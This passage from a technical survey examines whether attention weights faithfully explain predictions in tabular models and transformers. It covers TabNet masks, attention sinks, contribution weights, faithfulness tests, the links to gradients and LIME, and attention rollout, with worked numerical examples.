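$$\eta_b[i] = \sum_c \operatorname{ReLU}(d_{b,c}[i]), \qquad M^{\text{agg}}_{b,j} = \frac{\sum_i \eta_b[i]\,M_{b,j}[i]}{\sum_{j'}\sum_i \eta_b[i]\,M_{b,j'}[i]} .$$

The result is still a set of weights for one case. *Stable and Interpretable Deep Learning for Tabular Data* (2023), which presents a variant of TabNet, sums the masks over all steps and all cases to get a score for the whole dataset, and leaves out $\eta$. The following example, with one loan applicant and two steps, shows how including or omitting $\eta$ could matter.

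| | Age | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask at step 1 ($\eta = 1$) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Mask at step 2 ($\eta = 4$) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Combined, steps weighted by $\eta$ | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Combined, steps counted equally | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

For the same network and applicant, age is either a minor factor or nearly as important as debt. Arık and Pfister point out a problem with the weighted version, which is that a mask weight would correspond to importance if each step were linear, but the steps are not. Also, $\eta$ measures a step's output before the last layer, which may shrink or cancel that output.

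Merging the masks from different steps removes information about which columns might interact. Two columns in the same mask enter the same non-linear block, where the network can combine them in any way. The network adds the outputs of different steps together, so a column in one step can interact with a column in another only by influencing the later mask. *InterpreTabNet* (2024) shows that even the separate masks often do little to narrow down the possible interactions. Each TabNet mask picks out several columns for the same case, and in a network with the minimum of two steps, the two masks together used every column in the dataset. The paper proposes a training penalty that pushes the masks towards small, separate groups of columns. A strong penalty makes the masks easy to read but reduces accuracy.

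TabNet handles interactions between features well. Arık and Pfister trained it to classify poker hands from the suits and ranks of the cards, and it reached 99.2% accuracy, against 71.1% for XGBoost, a popular method that builds an ensemble of decision trees. But if the cards come in random order, a fair ranking of features across the whole dataset gives all five suit columns the same weight, whether the model checks that all five suits match, as for a flush, or just counts the hearts.

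#### Masks on data with a switch

Arık and Pfister also tested TabNet on synthetic data in which the 11th column decides whether the output depends on columns 1 and 2 or on columns 3 to 6. TabNet's masks gave weight to this switch column and almost none to the irrelevant columns. TabNet therefore did better than the attention model in the last section, which gave the switch no weight.

The design does not guarantee this, however. In the variant from 2023, the network computes the first mask from all the columns, so a column can influence which others get through even if its own weight is zero at every step. Arık and Pfister write that a column with a zero mask "should have no contribution to the decision". The mask does block the column's value, but the column can still affect the choice of mask. The published pictures also come from networks trained on 10 million examples, which gave sharper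 masks than the 10,000 used in the accuracy comparison.

That comparison measures AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The table gives the three datasets in which the relevant columns change from case to case.

| | Switch in column 11 | Second dataset | Third dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| All columns, no selection | 0.558 | 0.662 | 0.692 |
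| One correct list for the whole dataset | 0.774 | 0.784 | 0.858 |
| TabNet, columns chosen per case | 0.776 | 0.789 | 0.878 |

Most of the improvement comes from dropping columns that never matter, which a single list of columns for all cases can do. Choosing columns separately for each case adds 0.020 on the third dataset and almost nothing on the first. A model can therefore predict well with a single list even when that list describes individual cases poorly, and good accuracy is no evidence that the per-case masks are right.

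Real data has no correct ranking to compare a model's ranking with. For predicting income from census records, Arık and Pfister list the ranks of 12 columns under several methods and describe TabNet's ranking as consistent with the others. All the methods put age first, but SHAP ranks marital status second and TabNet ranks it ninth. The rank correlation works out at 0.64 between TabNet and SHAP, 0.71 between TabNet and XGBoost, and only 0.48 between SHAP and XGBoost. TabNet is therefore not an outlier, but the other methods don't agree on a ranking for it to match.

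### Sequential Attention

Yasuda and colleagues don't need to merge weights across rows because they learn one score $w_i$ per column and use it for every row. They choose $k$ columns, one per round. In each round, the columns already chosen enter the network unchanged, and the network multiplies every other column by its softmax weight. After some training, the method adds the column with the largest weight to the chosen ones and resets the scores.

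The weights are computed in rounds because columns can contain the same information. If a table has height in centimetres and height in inches, both are informative, and a network that computes its weights only once may rank both highly. Once height in centimetres is in the model, the other column adds nothing, and its weight can fall in the next round. Yasuda and colleagues tested how much the rounds matter by selecting 64 columns either one at a time or all at once, with the same amount of training.

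| Dataset | One at a time | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| ISOLET (spoken letters, 617 columns) | 93.4% | 78.2% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits, 784 pixels) | 96.3% | 93.2% |
| Activity (sensor readings, 561 columns) | 93.8% | 91.3% |
| Mice Protein (77 columns) | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The rounds made no difference for the mouse data, perhaps because its columns are less redundant. For ISOLET, the 64 columns with the highest weights were a much worse set than 64 columns chosen with regard to one another. A user who treats the top columns in a one-shot ranking as the best small set can therefore lose a lot of accuracy, even if every one of them is informative.

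Yasuda and colleagues also say what kind of importance the weight might approximate. With $S$ the set of columns already chosen and $\ell(S)$ the model's error when it uses only those, the marginal gain of column $i$ is

$$\ell(S) - \ell(S \cup \{i\}).$$

On MNIST, they calculated the true gains by training a separate model for each candidate pixel. The 50 pixels with the largest gains looked similar to the 50 with the largest attention weights, though the rank correlation weakened as $S$ grew. Relating the weights to gains is more precise than saying that they show importance. A column's gain depends on which columns are already in the model, so the column has no single importance.

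For linear regression, a variant without the softmax provably selects the same columns, apart from ties, as orthogonal matching pursuit, a classical algorithm that repeatedly adds the column most correlated with the current model's residuals. In practice, replacing the softmax with absolute values or squares of the scores also gave similar accuracy on most of six datasets. So at least here, how well the weights select columns has little to do with their being positive and summing to 1, which *RocketStack* cited in favour of reading them as relevance.

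The proof doesn't extend to neural networks. Yasuda and colleagues adapted orthogonal matching pursuit to neural networks and used it to select 50 ISOLET columns. Accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 92.0% for Sequential Attention. The proof also doesn't cover interactions, since a linear regression on the original columns has none. When the target is a pure product of two columns, neither column gives any marginal gain until the other is in the model. Sequential Attention might still find the pair, because all the unchosen columns are present at reduced strength during training, but no theorem guarantees it.

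### Excluding one column at a time

To account for interactions, Shaninah and colleagues compute attention once with each column left out, as the last section mentioned. For a table with $d$ columns, stacking the resulting vectors gives a $d \times d$ matrix $A$, in which $A_{ji}$ is the weight of column $i$ when column $j$ is missing. They then average and apply softmax:

$$\bar a_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} A_{ji}, \qquad r = \operatorname{softmax}(\bar a).$$

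The matrix does contain information about pairs. If the weight of the clotting test collapses when the blood-thinner column is missing, the two columns are probably connected. But the average then removes this information. Suppose that an excluded column gets no weight and the others share a total of 1. These two models have very different matrices:

| Excluded column | First model: weights of $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | Second model: weights of $x_1, x_2, x_3$ |
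|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0, 1 |
| $x_3$ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Average | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

Both models end up with the same three numbers. In the first, the two remaining columns always share the weight equally, whereas in the second, each column has one particular replacement.

With only two columns, even the matrix cannot distinguish the product from the average in the last section. Excluding one column leaves the other with all the weight, so both produce the same matrix. The Shapley interaction index can distinguish them because it also uses the output with neither column present, which excluding one column at a time never provides.

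The final softmax also shrinks the relative differences between averages that already lie between 0 and 1, so that no weight can be more than $e \approx 2.72$ times as large as another. For example, it turns averages of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into weights of 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26, which keeps their order but reduces the sixfold difference between the largest and smallest to a factor of 1.65.

Shaninah and colleagues report better rankings and accuracy on four public datasets. Their reference ranking comes from GradientSHAP, which uses gradients to approximate Shapley values. This ranking describes the model that supplied the gradients, so it is not a ground truth about the data. Shapley values also hide interactions, so a method could match the reference perfectly without revealing any. Shaninah and colleagues compare their ranking with one from XGBoost, a different type of model. If theirs is closer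 to the reference, the reason could be the neural network, the attention or the exclusion step.

The accuracy results have the same weakness, because the ablation removes the whole module. With the module, accuracy on a student performance dataset rises from 0.790 to 0.876, or from 165 to 183 correct predictions out of 209 test cases, a difference too large to dismiss as noise. On HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit, it rises only from 0.743 to 0.749. Either gain could come from using any learned feature weights, rather than from computing attention $d$ times. Separating these explanations would require a comparison that keeps the module but computes attention once, with every column present.

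### Separate weights for each case

Other researchers keep separate weights for each case and don't rank features across the dataset. Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *Context-Aware Feature Selection and Classification*, compare this to a loan officer who skims a whole application and then decides which few facts matter for it. One part of their network uses the full row to score each column and sets negative scores to zero. The other part classifies the case from the remaining columns, each multiplied by its score. The scores don't have to sum to 1, so they are not attention weights in the strict sense.

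Wang and Bilgic need labels showing which columns an expert would use for each case to train the first part. They found no tabular dataset with such labels, so they simulated two experts. One starts from a logistic regression and removes columns, least influential first, until the prediction flips. It keeps the column that caused the flip and all the more influential ones. The other uses the columns on the path a decision tree follows for the case.

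On credit-card customer data with 37 columns, the first expert used an average of 2.1 columns per customer and the network used 2.0. An attention network trained without the expert's labels used 15.4, and on company bankruptcy data it used 59.4 out of 64, even though its sparsemax layer could have set most weights to zero. Without those labels, attention doesn't reliably produce a short explanation. Training with them made a large difference on the credit-card data, raising the attention network's average score for classification and column selection from 0.549 to 0.745, not far below the 0.785 of Wang and Bilgic's own network.

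These explanations are short, and the second part of the network receives only the selected columns. But the first part receives every column, so one such as the blood-thinner flag can determine the selection without being selected, as in TabNet. And since the experts are simulated, the network learns from the labels which columns another model relied on, which may not be the ones a human would choose. Wang and Bilgic acknowledge that their findings may not apply fully to real experts.

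*TFWT*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, goes further and gives every cell of the table its own weight. All the weights start at 1. A transformer adjusts them according to the other features, and a separate classifier then uses the reweighted table. A final stage changes the weights again to make the columns less redundant. The weights are meant to improve prediction, and it would be risky to read them as explanations. A weight of 1.2 on someone's income shows that the transformer increased the number by a fifth, but the classifier might still ignore income.

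### Attention to rows instead of columns

Attention weights can also apply to the rows of the training data. In *Supervised learning pays attention*, Craig and Tibshirani (2025) fit a separate model for each new case, giving more weight to similar training cases. They first train a random forest and measure the similarity of two cases by the share of trees in which both end up in the same leaf. A softmax over these similarities gives each training row an attention weight. They then use the weights to fit a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. The final prediction combines the predictions of this local lasso and an ordinary lasso that weights all rows equally, in proportions chosen by cross-validation.

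The explanation for a case is then a list of coefficients and the training cases with the largest weights. Unlike attention weights on columns, coefficients have signs, so they can indicate whether a loan applicant should raise or lower a feature, at least for a change small enough not to affect the row weights. Each local model is additive, but comparing models can reveal interactions. Craig and Tibshirani group cases with similar coefficients, and a group with a large coefficient for the clotting test would show that the test matters for those cases, which the dataset average hides.

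How well the local model reflects a particular patient depends on how strongly the softmax favors similar rows. Similarities lie between 0 and 1, so the most similar row can get at most 2.72 times the weight of the least similar. Suppose 10% of the patients in the data are on blood thinners, and the forest separates them perfectly from the rest. For a new patient on blood thinners, this group's share of the total weight rises only to 23%. Ignoring the penalty, the local model then has coefficients of about 0.77 for $x_1$ and 0.23 for the clotting test, although the clotting test alone decides this patient's prediction. Craig and Tibshirani mention an optional temperature, which divides the similarities before the softmax. A temperature of 0.2 would raise the group's share to 94%.

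The method had lower error than the plain lasso on 11 of 12 public datasets. The reduction ranged from 0.2% for liver disorders to 93.6% for data on Facebook posts. The attention lasso's coefficients are readable, but more complex models were sometimes more accurate. For aircraft noise, the attention lasso reduced the squared error by 75% and LightGBM, another ensemble of trees, reduced it by 84%.

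Craig and Tibshirani took the idea from TabPFN, a foundation model for tables that also uses attention between rows. These weights identify the training cases behind a prediction but don't rank the columns. Other recent work, such as *RocketStack* (2025), still infers feature importance from attention to columns. If a model provides only row weights, the user has to change or hide columns and record how the output changes. Shapley values work this way, as does ProxySHAP, the 2026 interaction method. ProxySHAP needs only a model's outputs, so it can score pairs of columns regardless of how the network uses attention.

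## Why can an input with a large weight have a small effect?

An input adds its weight times its value vector, $\alpha_j v_j$, to the layer's output, so a large weight on a short vector can add less than a small weight on a long one.

Suppose a layer has two inputs whose value vectors have one entry each. The weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the values are 0.1 and 2. Multiplying each weight by its value gives contributions of 0.09 and 0.20, so the second input supplies 69% of the output with a tenth of the weight. If the first value is −0.1 instead, the first input contributes −0.09, so the input with 90% of the weight reduces the output to 0.11.

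The size of the first input's effect depends on how we change it. Reducing its value from 0.1 to zero lowers the output only from 0.29 to 0.20, because a large weight on a small value adds little. But the large weight also leaves less weight for the second input. If we delete the first input, softmax gives all the weight to the second, and the output rises to 2.

### The length of the value vector

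In a transformer, another matrix transforms each head's output before the layer adds the heads together. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) apply this matrix to each value vector before the weighted sum, which gives the same result because every step after the softmax is linear. If $f(x_j)$ is the transformed vector, the head's transformed output is $\sum_j \alpha_j f(x_j)$. They measure token $j$'s contribution by the length $\lVert \alpha_j f(x_j) \rVert$.

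An input with a large weight can have a small effect if its vector is short, because an attention head multiplies the vector by the weight. This explains a 2019 finding by Clark and colleagues about BERT, a transformer language model with 144 attention heads. BERT puts very large weights on the separator, a marker at the end of each passage, yet changing those weights didn't affect its predictions. When Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia extracts through BERT, the separator's vectors tended to be short where its weights were large. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator, −0.34 for the marker that opens the text, and −0.25 for commas and periods. The short vectors largely cancel the large weights, so these tokens add little to the heads' output.

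For all other tokens the correlation was only −0.06. The lengths still varied, with a standard deviation of about 22% of the mean in an average head, so two ordinary words with the same weight can contribute different amounts, though the difference is usually moderate. Part of the variation is systematic, because rarer words tend to have longer vectors. The rank correlation between frequency rank and vector length is 0.75, compared with 0.06 for frequency rank and weight. A heat map of weights therefore doesn't show that common words contribute less in BERT because their vectors are shorter.

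Kobayashi and colleagues also studied a German-to-English transformer. They matched each English word to the German word with either the largest weight or the longest weighted vector, and compared the matches with reference alignments. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with lengths. They could find this layer without the reference alignments by choosing the one with the longest weighted vectors on average. This rule worked when they matched German words to the English word the network had just received as input, but when they matched them to the word it was about to produce, the rule chose a layer with an error rate of 83%.

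### The direction of the value vector

Length can't distinguish a value of 0.1 from a value of −0.1. To include direction, Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, project each weighted vector onto the layer's output. With $\tilde v_j$ for the transformed value vector and $o_i$ for the output at position $i$, the contribution weight of token $j$ is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\, \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} = \alpha_{ij}\cdot\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\cdot\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j).$$

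An input's contribution weight is the product of its attention weight, the length of its value vector divided by the length of the output, and the cosine of the angle between those two vectors. The cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. Contribution weights sum to 1, as attention weights do, but they can be negative. In the example with a value of −0.1, the first input's contribution weight is 0.9 × (0.1/0.11) × (−1) = −0.82, and the second's is 1.82.

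In the toy classifier, only the first entry of the output, $o_1$, affects the prediction, and a lower $o_1$ makes "negative" more likely.

| Word | Attention weight | Length of weighted value | Contribution weight | Amount added to $o_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.24 | 0.49 | −0.20 | 0.49 |
| was | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0 |
| dull | 0.67 | 2.74 | 1.17 | −2.66 |

Only the last two columns show that "film" and "dull" have opposite effects. The word "was" has a small positive contribution weight because its vector points partly the same way as the output. But the last layer doesn't use that part, so "was" adds nothing to the prediction. Contribution weights describe what a token adds to the attention layer's output, and later layers may discard that contribution.

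Cunningham and Cirone tested the measure on four language models with seven to eight billion parameters: Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Deepseek-7B. In every layer they ranked the tokens, set the value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero, and recorded how much worse the model predicted the text. They then did the same with the lowest-ranked tokens, which should do little harm. They compared rankings by attention weight, by weight times vector length, by that product divided by the length of the output, and by the absolute contribution weight.

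On GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems, contribution weights did best in every model and at every removal rate, and raw attention weights did worst. The results on educational web pages were similar. LLaMA-3.1-8B also kept its accuracy on question-answering tests for longer when tokens were dropped according to their contribution weights. Adding direction to the measure improved it more than adding length did.

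The test somewhat favours contribution weights, because setting a value vector to zero removes exactly the term $\alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j$ that they measure and leaves the other weights in that layer unchanged. Deleting a word from the text would also redistribute its weight, as in the example where the output jumped to 2. The results are therefore good evidence about which tokens supply the output of attention layers, but weaker evidence about which words could be deleted from the text.

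In a separate analysis of LLaMA-3.1-8B, the attention weight alone explains 45% of the variance in contribution weights for tokens after the first. Multiplying the weight by the vector's relative length raises this to 58%, and multiplying it by the cosine instead raises it to 83%. Some improvement was inevitable, because the three factors together give the contribution weight by definition, but direction matters more than length here. For the first token of a text, the attention weight alone explains only 8%.

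### Attention sinks

The first token is a special case because it is usually an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention but adds little to the output. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used language models. Cunningham and Cirone found that in LLaMA-3.1-8B, it receives 71% of the attention on average but accounts for 14% of the contribution. In a model with one billion parameters, the figures were 63% and 24%.

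Almost any word can become a sink if it comes first. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) put each item in the vocabulary of seven Llama and Qwen models at the start of a text. More than 98% of the items developed the extreme internal values that usually accompany a sink, but they rarely did so in other positions. A large weight on the first word of a prompt therefore mostly reflects the word's position.

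#### Sinks as passive stores

One explanation for sinks is that the softmax makes the weights sum to 1 even if nothing in the text is relevant to the query. Lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change the weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If there are three tokens and all of them score −3, each still gets a third of the weight.

A head can put nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Transformers add the attention output to the vector that a position already has, so an output near zero leaves the position almost unchanged. Such a token, called an attention sink, absorbs attention that isn't useful elsewhere.

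Su and colleagues cite two kinds of evidence for this account. Sinks have unusually short value vectors in BERT, image models and large language models, and they mostly disappear when designers drop the requirement that the weights sum to 1. One variant of softmax adds 1 to the denominator, so three tokens that score −3 get about 4% of the weight each and the rest goes to no token. This variant reduced the first token's share of attention from 65% to 3.3%.

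In a related account, the sink acts as a constant because it adds nearly the same vector at every position in every text. When researchers gave GPT-2 a learned constant to use instead, the model no longer developed sinks.

#### Sinks as active suppressors

Cunningham and Cirone argue that sinks absorb spare attention and also cancel an unwanted push from later tokens. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the later tokens' value vectors have a cosine of about 0.2 with one another, so many small weights on them could add up to a push in one direction. The first token's value vector points slightly away from theirs, with a cosine of about −0.2, so attention to it would counteract that push.

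In the one-dimensional example with values of −0.1 and 2, the output is $2 - 2.1\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the first input's weight. The output is zero at a weight of about 0.95 but −0.1 at a weight of 1. Cunningham and Cirone observed the same pattern in an attention head of LLaMA-3.1-8B, whose output vector was shortest when the sink's weight was clearly below 1. This doesn't prove that the sink's vector points against those of the other tokens, because a sink vector at right angles to the others would also produce the pattern.

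They also shrank the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30, where the model has sinks. The shorter they made the vector, the worse the model predicted the text. If the sink held no useful information, shrinking the vector should have made little difference.

Cunningham and Cirone excluded sinks from the removal tests above by keeping every token whose vector was almost parallel to that of the start-of-text marker. In an appendix, they allowed sinks to be removed too. Removing the tokens with the largest attention weights then made the models collapse immediately, whereas removing those with the largest contribution weights made them deteriorate more gradually. Qwen3-8B has several sinks, some of which ranked as unimportant on most of the measures, and its performance fell early when the lowest-ranked tokens were removed.

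Cunningham and Cirone regard the collapse as a failure of attention weights, because the sinks carry little meaning. But a ranking normally scores well on an erasure test if removing its top tokens does a lot of damage, so by that standard the attention weights did well. The two readings assume different kinds of importance, since a sink can be essential to how the model runs and still provide no information about the text. A ranking with the sink on top would mislead someone who wants to know which words led to an answer, but it would be useful to an engineer deciding which tokens to delete from the model's memory.

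Neither experiment shows that the sink's function is suppression. If later layers rely on a constant vector from the sink, removing that vector would also hurt performance. Zeroing value vectors in the earliest layers may also have caused the collapse by stopping the sink from forming properly.

Sun and colleagues tested whether sinks are necessary by training new models with gates that could scale down each head's output depending on the current hidden state. The sinks disappeared, and the models predicted text about as well as without the gates. So a trained model may depend on its sinks even though a different design can do the same job without them. Sun and colleagues also conclude that sinks adjust the strength of different heads and make some of them concentrate on nearby words.

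The dispute is still open, and the answer may differ between types of model. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that sinks carry structured information about the whole input. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) reports that editing the sinks' scores or value vectors in image generators changes the picture.

On either account, a weight of 0.7 on the first token is poor evidence that the prediction relied on that token. Dropping the sink and rescaling the remaining weights makes a heat map easier to read but solves only part of the problem, because raw attention weights came last in Cunningham and Cirone's main tests even with the sinks left out.

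### Evidence against a prediction

Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show that a word counts against a prediction, as "film" does in the toy classifier. They are also the same for every class. "Dull" has a weight of 0.67 whether we are explaining "negative" or "positive", even though it counts against "positive".

In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how often this misleads. Their test removes the feature with the largest absolute score and measures the change in the model's confidence in its predicted class (leave-one-out). Removing a feature with a positive score should lower the confidence, and removing one with a negative score should raise it. The opposite result counts as a faithfulness violation. They ran the test on six tasks and nine datasets, and averaged the results over three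 ways of removing a feature. The table gives the share of violations for several methods.

| Score | Non-transformer attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Attention weight | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Weight × length of value vector | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Input × gradient | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| Weight × gradient for that weight | 6.9% | 28.7% |

In the transformers, the input with the largest attention weight counted against the prediction almost as often as a randomly chosen input would. Multiplying the weight by the length of the value vector helped only a little, since neither number shows whether an input counts for or against the prediction. Input times gradient did worse than random, so gradients alone are not a reliable remedy. The best method combined weights and gradients across all layers and still had 21.2% violations.

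Both transformers answered questions about pictures, while most of the other models classified text, so the gap between the columns may partly come from the task. Depth probably contributes too, since violations increased for almost every method when Liu and colleagues added layers to text classifiers.

The toy classifier shows why weight times gradient does well. The derivative of $o_1$ with respect to a word's weight is the first entry of that word's value vector. Multiplying this derivative by the weight gives the amount the word adds to $o_1$, which is the last column of the earlier table. The method therefore accounts for both the value vector and the layer that follows.

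Liu and colleagues then separated the sign of the gradient from its size:

| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News articles | Questions about pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × absolute gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

They correctly take the second row as evidence that signs are important. But the third row has no negative scores either, and its violation rates are even lower. The size of the gradient can help only by changing which feature ranks first. Raw attention weights therefore have two separate faults here: they lack a sign, and they often rank the wrong feature first.

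The test checks only one feature per input. The toy classifier passes because "dull" does support "negative", but the weight on "film" is still as misleading as before. A low violation rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the rest of a heat map is right.

### What gradients and LIME include

For a simple enough model, we can write down exactly what an attention weight omits that other explanations include. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) does this for a text classifier with a single attention layer. A special token supplies the query $q$. The model uses the attention weights to average the value vectors, $\tilde v = \sum_s \alpha_s v_s$, and a linear layer $W_\ell$ turns this average into a score. With several heads, the model averages their scores. It classifies the text as positive if the final score is above zero.

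Let $e_t$ be the vector that represents token $t$ at the start, from which the matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$ compute its key and value. For one head, the gradient of the score $f$ is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t\Big[\,W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,W_\ell\,(v_t - \tilde v)\,W_k^\top q\,\Big],$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The first term in the brackets covers the change in the token's value vector and how the last layer uses it. The second covers the change in the token's weight. A higher weight for one token means less for the others, so the effect on the score depends on how $v_t$ compares with the current average $\tilde v$.

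The word "was" in the toy classifier shows why the second term matters. It adds nothing to $o_1$, which is −2.17. But if its attention score rises slightly, it takes weight mainly from "dull", and $o_1$ increases at a rate of 0.09 × (0 + 2.17) = 0.20 per unit of score, which makes the review look less negative. For the same reason, deleting "was" made "negative" slightly more likely in the leave-one-out results.

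Both terms are multiples of $\alpha_t$, which partly explains why attention weights and gradients can correlate, but the correlation can be misleading. If we hold the attention weights fixed, as Jain and Wallace did, only the first term remains. In this one-head model, that term differs between tokens only in $\alpha_t$, so the length of the gradient is exactly proportional to the attention weight, however short the token's value vector is. Kobayashi and colleagues had already objected that the gradient of $\alpha v$ with respect to $v$ is just $\alpha$, which leaves out the size of $v$. Multiplying the gradient by the input $e_t$ takes that size into account, because the first term then becomes $\alpha_t W_\ell v_t$, the token's contribution to the score.

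LIME, which alters a text by replacing words with a placeholder for unknown words, leads to a similar expression. For one head, Lopardo and colleagues show that the coefficient of the word at position $t$ is approximately

$$\beta_t \approx \frac{3}{2}\,W_\ell\,\big(\alpha_t v_t - \alpha_{h,t} v_{h,t}\big),$$

where $\alpha_{h,t}$ and $v_{h,t}$ are the weight and value vector of the placeholder at that position. The proof assumes that all the words are different and that the model's maximum text length is much greater than the text's, with an error that shrinks as both grow. In their experiments the formula also worked well for reviews of a few dozen words, including some with repeated words.

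Unlike the attention weight, the coefficient includes the value vector, the last layer and a comparison with the placeholder. If $W_\ell v_t = 0$, as for "was", the word's own weight makes no difference to the coefficient. A word also gets a coefficient near zero if the placeholder happens to contribute about the same amount, so the choice of placeholder can make an influential word look unimportant.

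Lopardo and colleagues give an example from sentiment analysis in which explanation methods disagree. Averaging the attention weights over heads, or taking their maximum, ranks "popular" as the most important word in the text. Neither LIME nor any of the gradient methods ranks it first. All the methods rate "questionable" as important, but only LIME and gradient times input show that it makes the text more negative.

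The formulas don't apply directly to deeper networks, which stack many attention layers with non-linear steps between them. Lopardo and colleagues tested one review on a six-layer classifier. The correlation between LIME coefficients and the first layer's attention weights was −0.42, or 0.67 when they ignored the signs of the coefficients. The two measures were still related in that case, but theweights came from the first layer, where each value vector still comes from a single word.

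## Does the weight on a position belong to the input at that position?

A heat map colours the word "dull" by the attention weight on its position. In most models, that weight multiplies the hidden state at that position, not the word's own vector. The hidden state also contains information from other words, so part of the weight belongs to them.

### Mixing in recurrent encoders

The translation network of 2014 and many later text classifiers used a recurrent encoder, which reads the words in order and computes each hidden state from the current word and the previous state. Suppose that an encoder reads "film was dull" and computes each state after the first by averaging the current word's vector with the previous state. The first state is the vector for "film", the second is half "film" and half "was", and the third is half "dull", a quarter "was" and a quarter "film". We keep the attention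 weights of the toy classifier.

| Position | Attention weight | Share of "film" | Share of "was" | Share of "dull" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.24 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| was | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| dull | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Weighted sum of the states | | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

The position of "dull" has two thirds of the weight, but "film" contributes more to the result because every state contains some of it. Real recurrent encoders are non-linear and learn how much of the earlier state to keep, so the shares vary from text to text. Many also process the text from right to left, so every state can contain information from every word. This may be one reason Jain and Wallace found closer agreement between attention weights and gradients in models without a recurrent step.

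### Mixing in transformers

From the second layer on, the attention weights in a transformer apply to mixtures of tokens. Residual connections limit the mixing by adding each layer's output to the position's existing vector, so the position keeps a copy of its earlier content.

How much of a token is left at its own position after several layers? Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this in BERT, besides proving that different attention weights can give the same output. For a hidden state $e_j^l$ at position $j$ in layer $l$, they defined the contribution of input token $x_i$ as

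$$c_{ij}^l = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j^l/\partial x_i\rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j^l/\partial x_k\rVert},$$

which is the share of the state's sensitivity to small changes that comes from that token. Across 408 examples with an average of 58 tokens, the median contribution of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. Equal shares would be under 2%, so the token still counted for far more than an average one. But for 30% of the positions in the last two layers, some other token contributed more.

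Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map to recover the original token from its hidden state, choosing among the tokens of the same example. It recovered 93% of tokens correctly even in the last layer. A state can therefore identify its own word clearly while mostly depending on others, and a large weight on that state doesn't show whether the model is using its own word or the others. Much of the information mixed into a state came from only a few words away, which makes a heat map less misleading. The contribution from tokens more than ten positions away was largest in the deeper layers.

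A more recent but less direct measurement comes from image models. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) measured how strongly a classifier's output depended on concepts such as stripes in the hidden state of each image patch. This sensitivity varied a lot between patches in early layers but evened out in deeper ones. They suspect that this happens because attention spreads the information. The summary token also concentrated its attention on fewer patches in the deeper layers, so the largest weights appeared where a patch's hidden state was least specific to that patch.

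### Attention rollout

If attention mixes the tokens, the weights themselves might be used to undo the mixing. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposes two ways to trace attention back to the inputs. Both average the weights over the heads of each layer and then account for the residual connection. If $W$ is the matrix of averaged weights and $V_l$ holds the vectors in layer $l$, then $V_{l+1} = V_l + WV_l = (W+I)V_l$, where the identity matrix $I$ represents the copy that each position keeps. Halving $W+I$ gives $A = 0.5W + 0.5I$, whose rows each sum to 1.

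Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the first layer to the last. Suppose there are two tokens and two layers, and every attention weight is 0.5. Then

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25\\ 0.25 & 0.75\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A \cdot A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.625 & 0.375\\ 0.375 & 0.625\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first position in the top layer gets 0.625 from its own token and 0.375 from the other, although the raw weights on the two are equal. The product adds up all the paths through the network. The first token's contribution can stay at its position in both layers (0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625) or move to the second position and back (0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625), for a total of 0.625.

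The two halves in $A$ are an assumption, and if a layer's attention output is much shorter than the vector it is added to, the position keeps far more than half of its content. Rollout also omits the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, which transform each position's vector after the attention step, as You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*. Rollout would therefore pass on a large weight in full even if the value vector were close to zero.

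### Attention flow

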